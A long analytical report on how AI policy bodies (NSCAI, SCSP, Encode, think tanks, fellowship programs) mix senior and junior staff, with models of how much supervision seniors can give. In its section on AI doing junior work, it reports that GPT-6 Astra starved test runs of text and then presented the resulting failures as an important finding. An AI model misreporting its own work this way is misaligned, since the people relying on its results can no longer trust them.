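According to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four others held senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. NSCAI's list also includes a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a former federal communications regulator, a venture capitalist and Jason Matheny, then at CSET.

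For the executives, the commission was unpaid work on top of a demanding job. Commissioners testified to Congress, and some led a line of work, as Horvitz did on trustworthy and ethical AI. But the final report of March 2021 ran to 756 pages and came with draft laws and executive orders. Fifteen busy people are unlikely to have written all that themselves, and NSCAI's *Staff List* shows how much help they had:

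| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Executive staff and senior advisers | 7 |
| Research and analysis | 29 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 |
| Operations and legal | 6 |
| Interns | 23 |
| Outside contributors | About 60 |

The commission therefore had nearly two researchers for every commissioner. Its staff list has 44 names, more than the 26 staff its charter had estimated, perhaps because the list includes people who served at different times.

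The list doesn't include ages or show who drafted which chapter. Most of the people on it whose backgrounds are known were experienced officials. Three of the researchers were serving officers: an Army lieutenant colonel, an Air Force colonel and a Navy captain. Rama Elluru was a patent judge on loan from the US Patent and Trademark Office, and Joe Wang had been director for Russia on the National Security Council staff. In the *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks government agencies for lending civilian and military personnel and says that many of the full-time staff left important jobs to join.

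Mid-career officials, rather than new graduates, therefore probably did most of the drafting. The available biographies may make the staff look more experienced than they were, because several belong to people who later took senior jobs at the commission's successor. Other researchers may have been much younger. At least one intern, Katie Stolarczyk, worked for the team studying the government's AI workforce and later became an operations analyst at the commission.

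So the commission was less purely a senior body than its membership suggests. Its famous members set its direction and provided access, while a full-time staff did much of the research and writing. In this it resembled the mixed institutes, although its staff seem to have been older than GovAI's or IAPS's.

### What Congress adopted and what critics objected to

The commission's best-known result is the number of its recommendations in the defense bill Congress approved in December 2020. The commission said there were 19, and ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, reported more than 19. One recommendation directed the Pentagon to use an existing exchange program to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. Another made the head of the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office for expanding the military use of AI, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

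Congress approved the bill three months before the final report appeared, so these recommendations came from the commission's earlier work. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, already included a funding table and legislative language that a congressional aide could copy into a bill. This was probably a large part of the commission's success, and it depended at least as much on staff who knew how to write a law as on the members' fame.

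The commission's position also helped, because the lawmakers it advised had asked for the advice and had chosen most of its members. Another commission set up by Congress, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), announced that the same bill included 26 of its recommendations on cybersecurity. Its members were prominent too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of eminence from the effect of an invitation from Congress. It does suggest that getting 19 recommendations into the bill was not exceptional for such a body.

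The number also doesn't measure how important the recommendations were. Besides changes to reporting lines, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked in *Joint Written Testimony* for non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted an academy to train government technologists and a national supply of computing power and data for researchers. In comments published by CNAS (2021), an expert called the next defense act, which Congress passed in December 2021, a solid first step, but would have liked it to include more of the commission's proposals on recruiting talent and on research infrastructure.

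The main criticism concerned conflicts of interest. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told WIRED the commission was an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Its members' companies competed for Pentagon contracts, and Schmidt had invested in a Pentagon contractor, Rebellion Defense. The commission recommended that the Pentagon use commercial AI products to automate administrative work and use storage and computing from approved cloud companies.

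Five of the 15 commissioners came from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, including the chair, Schmidt. The scholar Lucy Suchman exaggerated when she described the members in Tech Policy Press as basically current and former chief executives and senior managers of big technology companies. A spokesperson for Schmidt said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had to sue for the commissioners' ethics forms and received them with details of the disclosures blacked out, so outsiders could not properly check his.

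Such conflicts are hard to avoid on a senior commission, because executives who know the technology industry well enough to advise on it usually have a stake in it. Recent graduates would have had fewer financial interests to declare, but Congress would have been very unlikely to ask a commission of them for advice.

### The commission's successor

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization with similar interests and no formal government backing. The commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive.

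SCSP kept the commission's senior network. Its board of advisors includes Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who nominated Schmidt to the commission. SCSP also lists more than 80 current and former expert advisers, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and five former commissioners. Martijn Rasser, whom WIRED quoted in 2021 praising the commission's strategy, is now a vice president at SCSP.

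SCSP's *Who We Are* listed 44 staff below the top leadership in 2026, 13 of whom had worked for the commission. The biggest difference from the commission is a layer of permanent junior posts. SCSP has 13 associate directors, as many as its vice presidents and senior directors combined. Despite their title, they are junior staff whose biographies mostly list degrees, internships and research assistant jobs. Four had earlier worked at SCSP as research assistants or policy analysts, so SCSP promotes some of its junior staff.

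SCSP's intelligence team has people at three levels. William Usher, the senior director, spent 32 years at the CIA. Nandita Balakrishnan, a director, has a doctorate in political science and was a CIA analyst. Carina Ritcheson, the associate director, joined after a master's degree in international security. SCSP doesn't publish how the three divide their work, but Matheny recommended this mix of seniority for projects at RAND.

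SCSP seems to have hired few of its juniors for their technical knowledge. Only two of the 13 associate directors have engineering degrees, although SCSP also employs a junior AI engineer. As at CSET, some of the technical expertise comes from people well into their careers. James Ryseff, for example, was a software engineer for 14 years and then an analyst at RAND for seven.

SCSP probably moved toward a mix of senior and junior staff because it was permanent. A temporary commission could borrow colonels and patent judges from agencies that went on employing them. A private organization has to hire its own staff, which makes juniors more attractive, and it lasts long enough to train them. But SCSP has not explained its hiring this way, and there is no known count of its recommendations that became law to show whether the change improved its results.

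### Encode's student network

Revanur started Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020 because she worried about the use of algorithms in criminal justice. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had thought at the time that the main danger was people trusting AI systems that were not good enough. ChatGPT came out during her first year at Stanford and persuaded her that AI might become far more capable than most people expected. Encode then turned to catastrophic risks as well.

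According to an older version of its website, Encode Justice had 1,000 high school and college student members in more than 40 US states and 30 countries. It also had an advisory council that covered subjects such as healthcare, labor and national security. Local chapters did some of the work. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) interviewed the North Carolina chapter, which consisted of high school and college students and had a student leader.

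The network could persuade many people to call their members of Congress. But Revanur found it very hard to turn unpaid students' work into political results, and decided the benefits did not justify the effort. She also became uncomfortable with claiming to speak for the public, whose opinions on AI vary widely and are often vague. Encode now recruits groups that already have firm views, such as child safety organizations and musicians who fear voice cloning, and lets them speak for themselves.

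This is the clearest judgment of a junior-only approach from anyone who has run one. Revanur has some reason to defend the strategy that replaced that approach, but little reason to belittle the network she built as a teenager. Her complaint was as much about volunteers as about youth, so a group of paid 22-year-olds might have done better.

At least one of Encode's later leaders did come from the network. Adam Billen, who belonged to the council's group on democracy, is now co-executive director.

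### One bill vetoed, one signed

Encode's main achievement is its part in two California bills introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have regulated the largest AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. Encode co-sponsored it, a formal role in which an outside organization in California can join the negotiations over a bill's text. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur*, a record from a California news site, shows that Revanur testified on the bill in April and June 2024.

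The students had allies with more experience. The lawyer Nathan Calvin led the work with Wiener and Encode while at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to Encode's page *Nathan Calvin*. The bill's supporters included labor unions and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The bill passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating such models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They recommended that companies disclose more and that whistleblowers be protected. Both ideas became central to SB 53, which Encode also co-sponsored and Newsom signed in 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report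 safety concerns.

By then Calvin had joined Encode. In July 2025 he testified for it twice on SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Nathan Calvin*. A lawyer, though only 29, had thus replaced Encode's student founder as the public face of its campaign in the legislature.

A skeptic could argue that SB 53 would have passed anyway, since it was weaker than SB 1047, followed the advice of the governor's own experts and came when lawmakers were more worried about AI. Revanur accepts much of this and doesn't describe the law as a victory against the odds. She replies that SB 1047 had already introduced legislators to the idea of regulating advanced AI, brought a coalition together and led Newsom to convene the experts. If she is right, a large part of Encode's contribution came through SB 1047, even though that bill failed.

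She also says that industry lobbyists wanted to remove the parts of SB 53 that cover models a company uses internally but has not released, and that Encode fought to keep them. The law gives employees a secure way to report dangers from such models to the state. Her account is plausible because Encode co-sponsored the bill and so took part in the negotiations. Seve Christian, the senator's lead staffer on SB 53, could probably say how much Encode mattered, but has since become Encode's director of California policy and is no longer an independent witness.

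Encode lost the argument over outside audits, which were central to the original version of SB 53. An audit might have helped in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the plan did not require them because the model could not work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability. An outside auditor could at least have given a second opinion before the release.

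Illinois later passed a law that does require such audits, with Encode's support. OpenAI also backed that bill, and in August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Revanur thinks pressure from OpenAI's own employees and the failure of its earlier political strategy had a lot to do with the company's change of mind, and she does not claim that Encode caused it.

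### How Encode hired experienced staff

Encode was still tiny when SB 53 became law. That October, Goldman (2025) wrote about it in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. The count of three may leave out Revanur, who was still a student. By mid-2026, Encode's website listed ten people.

The newer staff brought more experience of government. Brian McGrail had clerked for two federal judges, practiced law and advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Christian had worked in the California legislature for seven years. Claire Larkin had been chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Jesse Rothman had directed a task force on AI and criminal justice. Encode doesn't give their starting dates, but it had only three people in October 2025, so few of them can have worked there then. They therefore explain little of its success with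 SB 53, though they may have helped in Illinois.

Calvin's arrival mattered more for SB 53, and the small campaign soon had reason to want a lawyer. In early 2025 Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Late that summer, during the final negotiations over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's house at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company called this routine litigation. Revanur recalls worrying that Encode's private messages with legislators might become public.

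Opponents also used the staff's youth against them. A 2025 newspaper column carried by Jewish World Review reported that people at the state capitol called them "backpack kids". But Revanur's main complaint was that the other side had better connections and more money. Some technology lobbyists had known legislators for 10 or 15 years, and Encode could make a careful case for months and still lose to them. Hiring Wiener's former staffer was a quick way to gain some of those relationships.

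Encode's work has also grown beyond passing bills. It wants the state offices enforcing the new laws to have enough expert staff, and it helps run a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Billen leads monthly calls for hundreds of allied groups. This work requires people who can read legislation closely and whom officials trust, and having many volunteers helps much less.

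Even so, Encode has not become a mixed organization in the usual sense. According to Encode's published biographies, none of its staff has clearly held a high post or spent a decade in the field. The more experienced employees work under young leaders, who hired them for particular skills. By 2026, Revanur herself had spent six years in AI policy and had appeared on TIME's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, so she was junior more in age than in standing.

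### Comparing organizations with different jobs

Counting laws would be a poor way to decide which of these approaches worked better. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* defines a congressional commission as a temporary, independent body that Congress creates to advise it. Such a commission therefore has an audience from the start, whereas Encode had to find a legislator willing to take up its ideas. Encode's bills also imposed duties on companies that lobbied against them, while many of the commission's proposals offered those companies business. A think tank has a different job from either, and can reasonably count a useful dataset or a well-trained official as a success even if no law follows.

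A tally of policy successes could be misleading, because the commission and Encode could both claim credit for the same policy. In their 2021 testimony, Schmidt and colleagues asked the government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 made it official policy that launching a nuclear weapon must always require positive human action, and Encode claims to have got that provision into law. There is no known evidence that Encode took the idea from the commission, and the government had followed the same principle before either organization got involved.

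Comparing each organization with its own past avoids comparing organizations that do different jobs, but other conditions also changed over time. Encode achieved more in state legislatures after it gave up on its volunteer network, but over the same years ChatGPT and its successors made politicians far more interested in AI. SCSP added juniors but also lost the commission's official status, so comparing it with the commission can't show whether the juniors helped.

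The reasons for the staffing changes are clearer than their effects. Encode needed people who could negotiate legal text and deal with established lobbyists, and had them work under its young leaders. SCSP could no longer rely on staff lent by the government, so it needed its own, and it placed recent graduates under the commission's former officials.

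## How many junior researchers a senior can supervise, and how soon they become useful

SCSP and the four institutes can take on only as many juniors as their senior staff have time to supervise. If an organization has S senior staff who can each supervise for h hours a week, and each junior needs m hours of supervision a week, the organization can supervise at most S × h / m juniors.

A hypothetical institute with four seniors who each have five hours a week for supervision, and juniors who each need two of those hours, can supervise at most ten juniors (4 × 5 / 2). If fundraising and meetings leave each senior only two hours a week, the limit falls to four, though the institute's staff page won't show the change. Matheny's idea of seniors as mentors who give each project a few hours works only while they have those hours.

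An organization can also reduce m by giving part of the supervision to managers or coaches, as GovAI and IAPS do. If the managers or coaches take over one of the two hours, the same four seniors can support 20 juniors. MATS employs research managers to guide and coordinate the researchers in its training program.

The total number of meetings is still high. In summer 2026, IAPS had 28 fellows who each met a coach and a mentor every week, which meant 56 meetings a week. Twenty of those were with its senior fellows, who came to learn. If the spring 2027 cohort reaches 45 fellows, the same schedule will require 90 a week.

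The limit rises when juniors become supervisors themselves. Suppose two of the ten juniors in the example stay, and after two years they need no more supervision and can each supervise others for five hours a week. The institute then has 30 hours of supervision a week instead of 20, enough for 15 juniors. But many junior think tank staff leave after about two years, just when they could start supervising others.

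### What employers say they lack

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in AI safety. Most of the interviews were about technical research, such as experiments on AI models, and fewer were about governance.

On the technical side, a shortage of supervisors was a major limit on growth, even where organizations had the money to hire. Each senior researcher could mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring fell. Employers responded by hiring people who needed little supervision, and they trusted a recommendation from a colleague they knew more than credentials, interviews or publications. This reduces the time seniors spend mentoring each junior, but it shuts out people who would have done well with a few months of help. Some larger organizations could have managed more staff but had internal caps on hiring.

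An earlier MATS report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and found that growing organizations of 10 to 30 people prioritized managers and good communicators, as well as people who could run experiments. It covered only technical research.

Interviewees in governance described a different gap. Many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a rule gets made. According to Teichman, much of this cannot be learned from reading. A former official who supervises a computer scientist can teach some of it, which is a good argument for the mixed model. But the interviewees themselves suggested placing newcomers directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, where they would take part in real policy negotiations.

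*In AI governance, let the non-EA world train you first* makes a similar case for starting a career at ordinary institutions such as the OECD. Training newcomers there takes none of an AI institute's supervision time, but the institute has to wait for them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, covering what organizations and individuals published about hiring over roughly three years. For technical research, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026 and finds that experienced mentors are scarce. Zurek relies heavily on the MATS interviews and other MATS material, so this finding does not independently confirm the interviews. Zurek also reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, although they need not be great researchers. Organizations that use managers to save senior researchers' time may therefore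 face a shortage of managers instead.

The evidence on policy is much thinner. Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. The guess is plausible, since GovAI and IAPS alone had 110 fellows in 2025. Unpublished data suggested that employers wanted experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge. An institute can sometimes combine the two kinds of knowledge by pairing two people, but it can't produce an experienced political operator that way.

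Zurek found "close to zero" public information about what governance organizations need, and the most thorough public account was from 2023. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and was less certain about policy than about any other area. The demand for senior operators is consistent with GovAI's search for a head of US policy, but outsiders can't check the data behind that demand.

One of Zurek's findings also casts doubt on the idea that supervision is the main limit. At least a few governance fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. Those programs apparently had enough supervisors but too few applicants they considered good enough. They may have set their standards too high or selected poorly. Zurek suspects that programs lose promising people partly by chance, because staff with thousands of applications can give each one very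 little time. GovAI accepts about 0.5 percent of applicants, which leaves a lot of room for such mistakes.

In 2023, a commenter on *AI strategy career pipeline*, an online forum discussion, thought the bigger problem in AI governance was a lack of permanent jobs after fellowships. Such jobs still seem scarce. CSET, GovAI and IAPS together list or employ about 140 people, fewer than the number who seem to complete fellowships in one year. Governments and companies hire many of these graduates, but an institute that wants to keep more of them needs permanent supervisors as well as money for salaries.

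### Whether short timelines favor senior hires

Whether a close deadline is a reason to hire seniors depends on how long juniors take to train and what they can do during training.

If the deadline is T months away and training takes t months, a junior who is no use until trained contributes T − t months of work, or nothing if training lasts past the deadline. A junior who is partly useful from the start contributes something even if the deadline comes before training ends. The illustrative figures below give each junior's total contribution in months of a trained researcher's work.

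| Training needed | Value during training | Deadline in 1 year | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 | 30 | 54 |
| 2 years | None | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 years | Half that of a trained researcher | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 6 years | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why someone who expects a deadline within five years would avoid a six-year doctorate. The two middle rows differ only in whether the junior is useful while learning. With a one-year deadline, a junior who isn't useful while learning contributes nothing.

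Juniors can often do useful work early if someone else chooses the question and checks the result. For example, Georgetown students worked on CSET's early reports, and a research assistant began IAPS's work on chip smuggling. But few people could advise a senator alone after six months. The claim that juniors take too long to become useful is therefore much stronger for work with officials than for collecting data or reviewing literature.

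Junior researchers can also do useful work during formal training. Someone who joins GovAI's Washington fellowship in June 2027 might publish something useful by the end of that summer, even if they need two years, until mid-2029, to become fully independent.

However, supervision takes time that seniors could spend on other work. In a 40-hour week, a junior who is half as productive as a trained researcher does the equivalent of 20 hours' work. If supervising the junior takes two hours of a senior's time, it is worthwhile unless one senior hour is worth more than ten hours of a trained researcher's. A senior's time is probably not worth that much normally, but it might be in the last weeks before a vote, when the senior could spend those two hours with the staff drafting the bill. There is also less time left by then to benefit from the supervision.

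The case for hiring a senior is strongest when the current supervisors have no time left, so two institutes that expect the same deadline could sensibly make different hires. In the institute with four seniors and ten juniors, an eleventh junior would get no supervision or would take it from the others. A fifth senior would do their own work and add five hours of supervision, enough for two more juniors. But if the four seniors were supervising only five juniors, the institute could add a junior at once, probably for less money than a senior.

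Hiring senior people also takes time, as GovAI's search in Washington suggests, and an official who is new to AI then has to learn the subject. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* says that people in well-paid careers may also need a grant to support them while they change fields, partly to show that the field wants them. If, for illustration, it takes four months to find someone and three months for them to learn, a one-year deadline leaves five months of full work. That is less than the first junior in the table contributes, although five months of a well-connected official's work may be worth far more.

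Nobody knows the deadline. If it is equally likely to be one year or five years away, a junior researcher who takes two years to become useful would contribute nothing in the first case and 36 months of useful work in the second, an average of 18 months. An institute that planned only for the one-year deadline would expect no useful work from that person.

### The case for aligned young hires

Critics had complained that people who award grants for AI governance have little experience of political advocacy. When Zurek put this to one such grantmaker, the grantmaker replied that few candidates have both experience and "value alignment", meaning that they share the community's priorities, especially its concern about catastrophic risks from AI. The grantmaker said experienced outsiders do not always work out, and thought it was usually better to hire a young person and let them learn, since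 alignment and initiative don't depend on experience.

The grantmaker gave two further reasons. Moving an experienced person into grantmaking takes them away from other important work. Advocates also learn less from years of advocacy than one might expect, because they get little clear feedback on which of their actions helped.

Zurek reports the opposing view, from 80,000 Hours and others, that people usually move into grantmaking later in their careers, after they have learned a field well enough to judge proposals and spot errors. Zurek also points out that the anonymous grantmaker started young, and so was defending a path like their own. But some grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, have said that junior people can contribute there, and one of them took the job straight after graduate school.

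The grantmaker was talking about people who give away money, so only part of the argument applies to policy institutes. Letting someone learn takes time and a supervisor, and an institute may be short of both. If the point about feedback is right, a former official's judgment about what works may be less reliable than it sounds. But the official still has contacts that an aligned graduate lacks, and an institute that needs meetings with officials can't wait for the graduate to build them. Hiring for shared priorities also tends to produce staff who agree with each other and with their funder, which makes it harder to persuade critics such as Senator Cruz that the research is independent.

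### Whether AI now does junior work

If AI could do the work of junior researchers, institutes might need fewer of them. The closest test of whether it can comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and does work similar to a technical think tank's. In October 2026, it tried six AI models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

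*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor might have to catch the same mistake in a new graduate's draft. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

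*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's level in analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an institute could not simply have one model review another's drafts. Still, the best score was 17 points higher than in October, so the gap is closing fast if the two rounds are comparable.

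Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, with weaknesses that are no longer simple errors. This is compatible with Epoch's results because a draft can be remarkably good and still fail an employer's checklist, and because Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of a junior think tank job. The CNAS research assistant who organizes roundtables and foreign trips is therefore less at risk from AI than one who spends all week making charts.

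The trend is similar in other paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects AI completed at least as well as a professional rose more than sixfold, from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent with Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests. Many of the projects involved design, architecture or video, so the 15.8 percent figure is a poor guide to how well AI does policy research.

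AI may also make supervision scarcer. The people Teichman interviewed said that experienced engineers use AI coding tools much better than beginners, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. If the same is true of policy research, a junior with an AI model might write twice as many drafts, and a senior would still have to review each one. In the illustrative institute, m would rise from two hours to four and the limit would fall from ten juniors to five, so the seniors would review no more drafts than before.

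In 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Helen Toner that AI now let him produce data visualizations in two hours that he had once assumed would require a team and budget like CSET's. Toner described what a larger team could still do that an individual could not. One CSET project worked out which names in a huge collection of text refer to the same organization, so that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both count as Google. The data team used language models for this, but people designed the process and checked the results, which were far better than earlier ones. The team also compared models to learn when a job needed an expensive one rather than a cheaper, faster one.

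Models have improved a lot since then, and one researcher could probably now do more of this alone. Struyk's solo star, who once needed an assistant or two, can have an AI model search the literature and write the code, but would also have to check all of it. In a team, junior researchers can do much of that checking if they know enough to notice when the model is wrong.

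## How widely the mix spread and how the results compare

The mix of senior leaders and junior researchers is common in AI policy beyond the four institutes, but think tanks had much of it before they took up AI. Five other organizations illustrate both points. CNAS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are Washington think tanks with technology programs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises the British government on extreme risks, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studies the legal problems that AI raises.

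### Staff at five more organizations

In the table below, people count as senior if a published biography gives them ten years of relevant experience or a former high post, and as junior if it shows they are in roughly their first five years of work. Many staff pages give only a title, so there directors, heads of unit and senior fellows count as senior, while associate fellows, researchers, research scholars, assistants and interns count as junior. Everyone in between counts as middle. The numbers exclude support staff and outside affiliates. They come mainly from CNAS's *Technology & National Security*, CSIS's *Staff and Experts*, the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* and the team pages of CLTR and LawAI.

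| Organization | Senior | Middle | Junior | Seniors with a confirmed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS technology program, December 2026 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| CSIS technology and AI programs, March 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Carnegie technology program, September 2026 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| CLTR, May 2024 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LawAI, undated | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The figures for CSIS and LawAI are minimums. CSIS's list omits even the director of its AI center, Aalok Mehta, whom the table includes.

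Short profiles and appointment notices confirm long experience or a high post for only four of the 23 seniors, so the other 19 are counted as senior because of their titles. Mehta had held senior jobs at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives, and had worked on policy at OpenAI and Google, according to CSIS (2025). Alejandro Mayorkas, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, was Secretary of Homeland Security. Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, had been head of external affairs at Britain's Department for International Development, according to a biography from CSER, a research center at Cambridge University.

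CLTR listed the fourth, Tommy Shaffer Shane, as an AI policy manager, which sounds like a middle rank. But he has spent over ten years leading teams on technological risks, including one that ran a £10 million program in the British technology department, according to CNAS's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*. Cullen O'Keefe directs LawAI's research, which sounds senior, but LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* dates his law degree to 2019, so he counts as middle. Spencer Amdur, a former litigator at the Justice Department and the American Civil Liberties Union, is a senior research scholar at LawAI, according to LawAI's *Spencer Amdur*. LawAI advertises that post as a one-year job in which its researchers act as mentors. It may therefore have experienced lawyers learning from younger specialists, much as IAPS does.

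Four of the five organizations employ both senior and junior researchers. The exception is CLTR, which in 2024 had five heads and founders, three policy managers and nobody with a junior policy title. Hamish Hobbs, who has advised several governments (OECD, *Hamish Hobbs*), has since taken over as head of its AI policy work. A small institute that mostly advises one government may have little use for research assistants, though CLTR has not explained its staffing this way.

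Job advertisements suggest that senior staff also direct the juniors' work, as the mixed model requires. CNAS's *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* requires the hire to manage and mentor junior research staff and give them regular feedback. CSIS wanted a deputy director for its AI center who would spend about 75 percent of their time on research, including supervising research staff. These advertisements describe what employers hope for, so they don't show how much supervision juniors actually get.

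CNAS has also deliberately hired a mix of senior and junior people. In December 2025 it announced that Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in a State Department office, would join its AI work along with two juniors, James Sanders and Liam Epstein. Sanders had studied AI trends at Epoch AI and worked as a quantitative trader, and Epstein had just finished a master's degree at Cambridge. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the program, said in CNAS (2025) that the three brought "high-level government experience, advanced quantitative analysis, and substantive expertise". A year later Remler was still a senior fellow, Sanders had become an adjunct, and the program's page did not list Epstein. If both juniors left the staff, CNAS had less than a year to benefit from training them.

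### What is old and what is new

The practice of pairing senior fellows with research assistants is much older than AI policy, as Struyk's account of solo stars in the early 1990s shows. At CSIS, the Aerospace Security Project has a director, a deputy and one research assistant, and a chair in military strategy has a research associate. CSIS's programs on India, energy and trade are staffed similarly. A technology program there would probably have been staffed the same way even if AI safety donors had never taken an interest in Washington.

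In the older arrangement, the junior mainly helps with the senior's projects. The Carnegie Endowment's 2023 advertisement, *Research Analyst, Technology and International Affairs Program*, offered a job supporting scholars on two or three projects. The arrangement at the AI institutes looks newer in three ways: more of the juniors have technical training, some choose their own research questions, and many come on short fellowships that an outside donor pays for. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, about twice the number of its full-time staff.

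LawAI has a career ladder much like GovAI's, with ten-week fellowships, one-year scholar posts and long-term research fellowships. Jonas Freund, now at GovAI, helped start the 2019 Harvard Law School project that became LawAI, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. He might have carried the idea between them, but there is no known account of either organization copying the other's ladder.

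Mixed staffing is therefore usual, but it is harder to say whether it was once less common. No known count covers the same programs in 2016 or 2019, and five organizations are a small sample. The technical fellowships are easier to trace because donors and hosts published names.

### How donors paid for technical fellows

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a Technology Policy Fellowship, which would place people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Applicants did not need policy experience. Open Philanthropy explained how it would work:

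- Fellows bound for think tanks and agencies had eight weeks of part-time training, about seven hours a week, and a weekend in Washington. Those going to Congress trained full-time for three weeks.
- They then had to find a host, with coaching and introductions to hiring managers. Anyone who found none left the program.
- Junior fellows at think tanks got six months, renewable once. Everyone else got a year, also renewable once.

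In a program designed to bring technical people into Washington, think tanks could take two kinds of fellow. Junior fellows were recent graduates who would mostly help with existing research, write short pieces and organize events, much as an ordinary research assistant does. More experienced fellows could lead projects and brief policymakers.

Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on the first cohort of 15, or about $191,000 per person, including the costs of running the program. Ten of them went to think tanks and other nonprofits: two each to Brookings, Carnegie and the Center for Health Security, and one each to CSET, CSIS, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Three went to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

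Ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI, and six of those had done graduate work in computer science, machine learning or physics. Max Katz, who went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, had worked at Nvidia, where he helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers. Matt O'Shaughnessy came to Carnegie after a doctorate in machine learning. Only four of the 15 were junior fellows, so the program brought institutions technical knowledge more than it brought them junior people.

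Hosts had good reason to accept, because they got a trained specialist for a year and someone else paid. Their senior staff supplied the political knowledge that the specialist lacked. This spread something like the mixed model without requiring think tanks to recruit technical staff themselves. It is less clear what happened when the money ran out. Carnegie has several AI researchers today, but it might have hired them anyway.

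The people running the program for Open Philanthropy turned it into the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked at CSET. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. It had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

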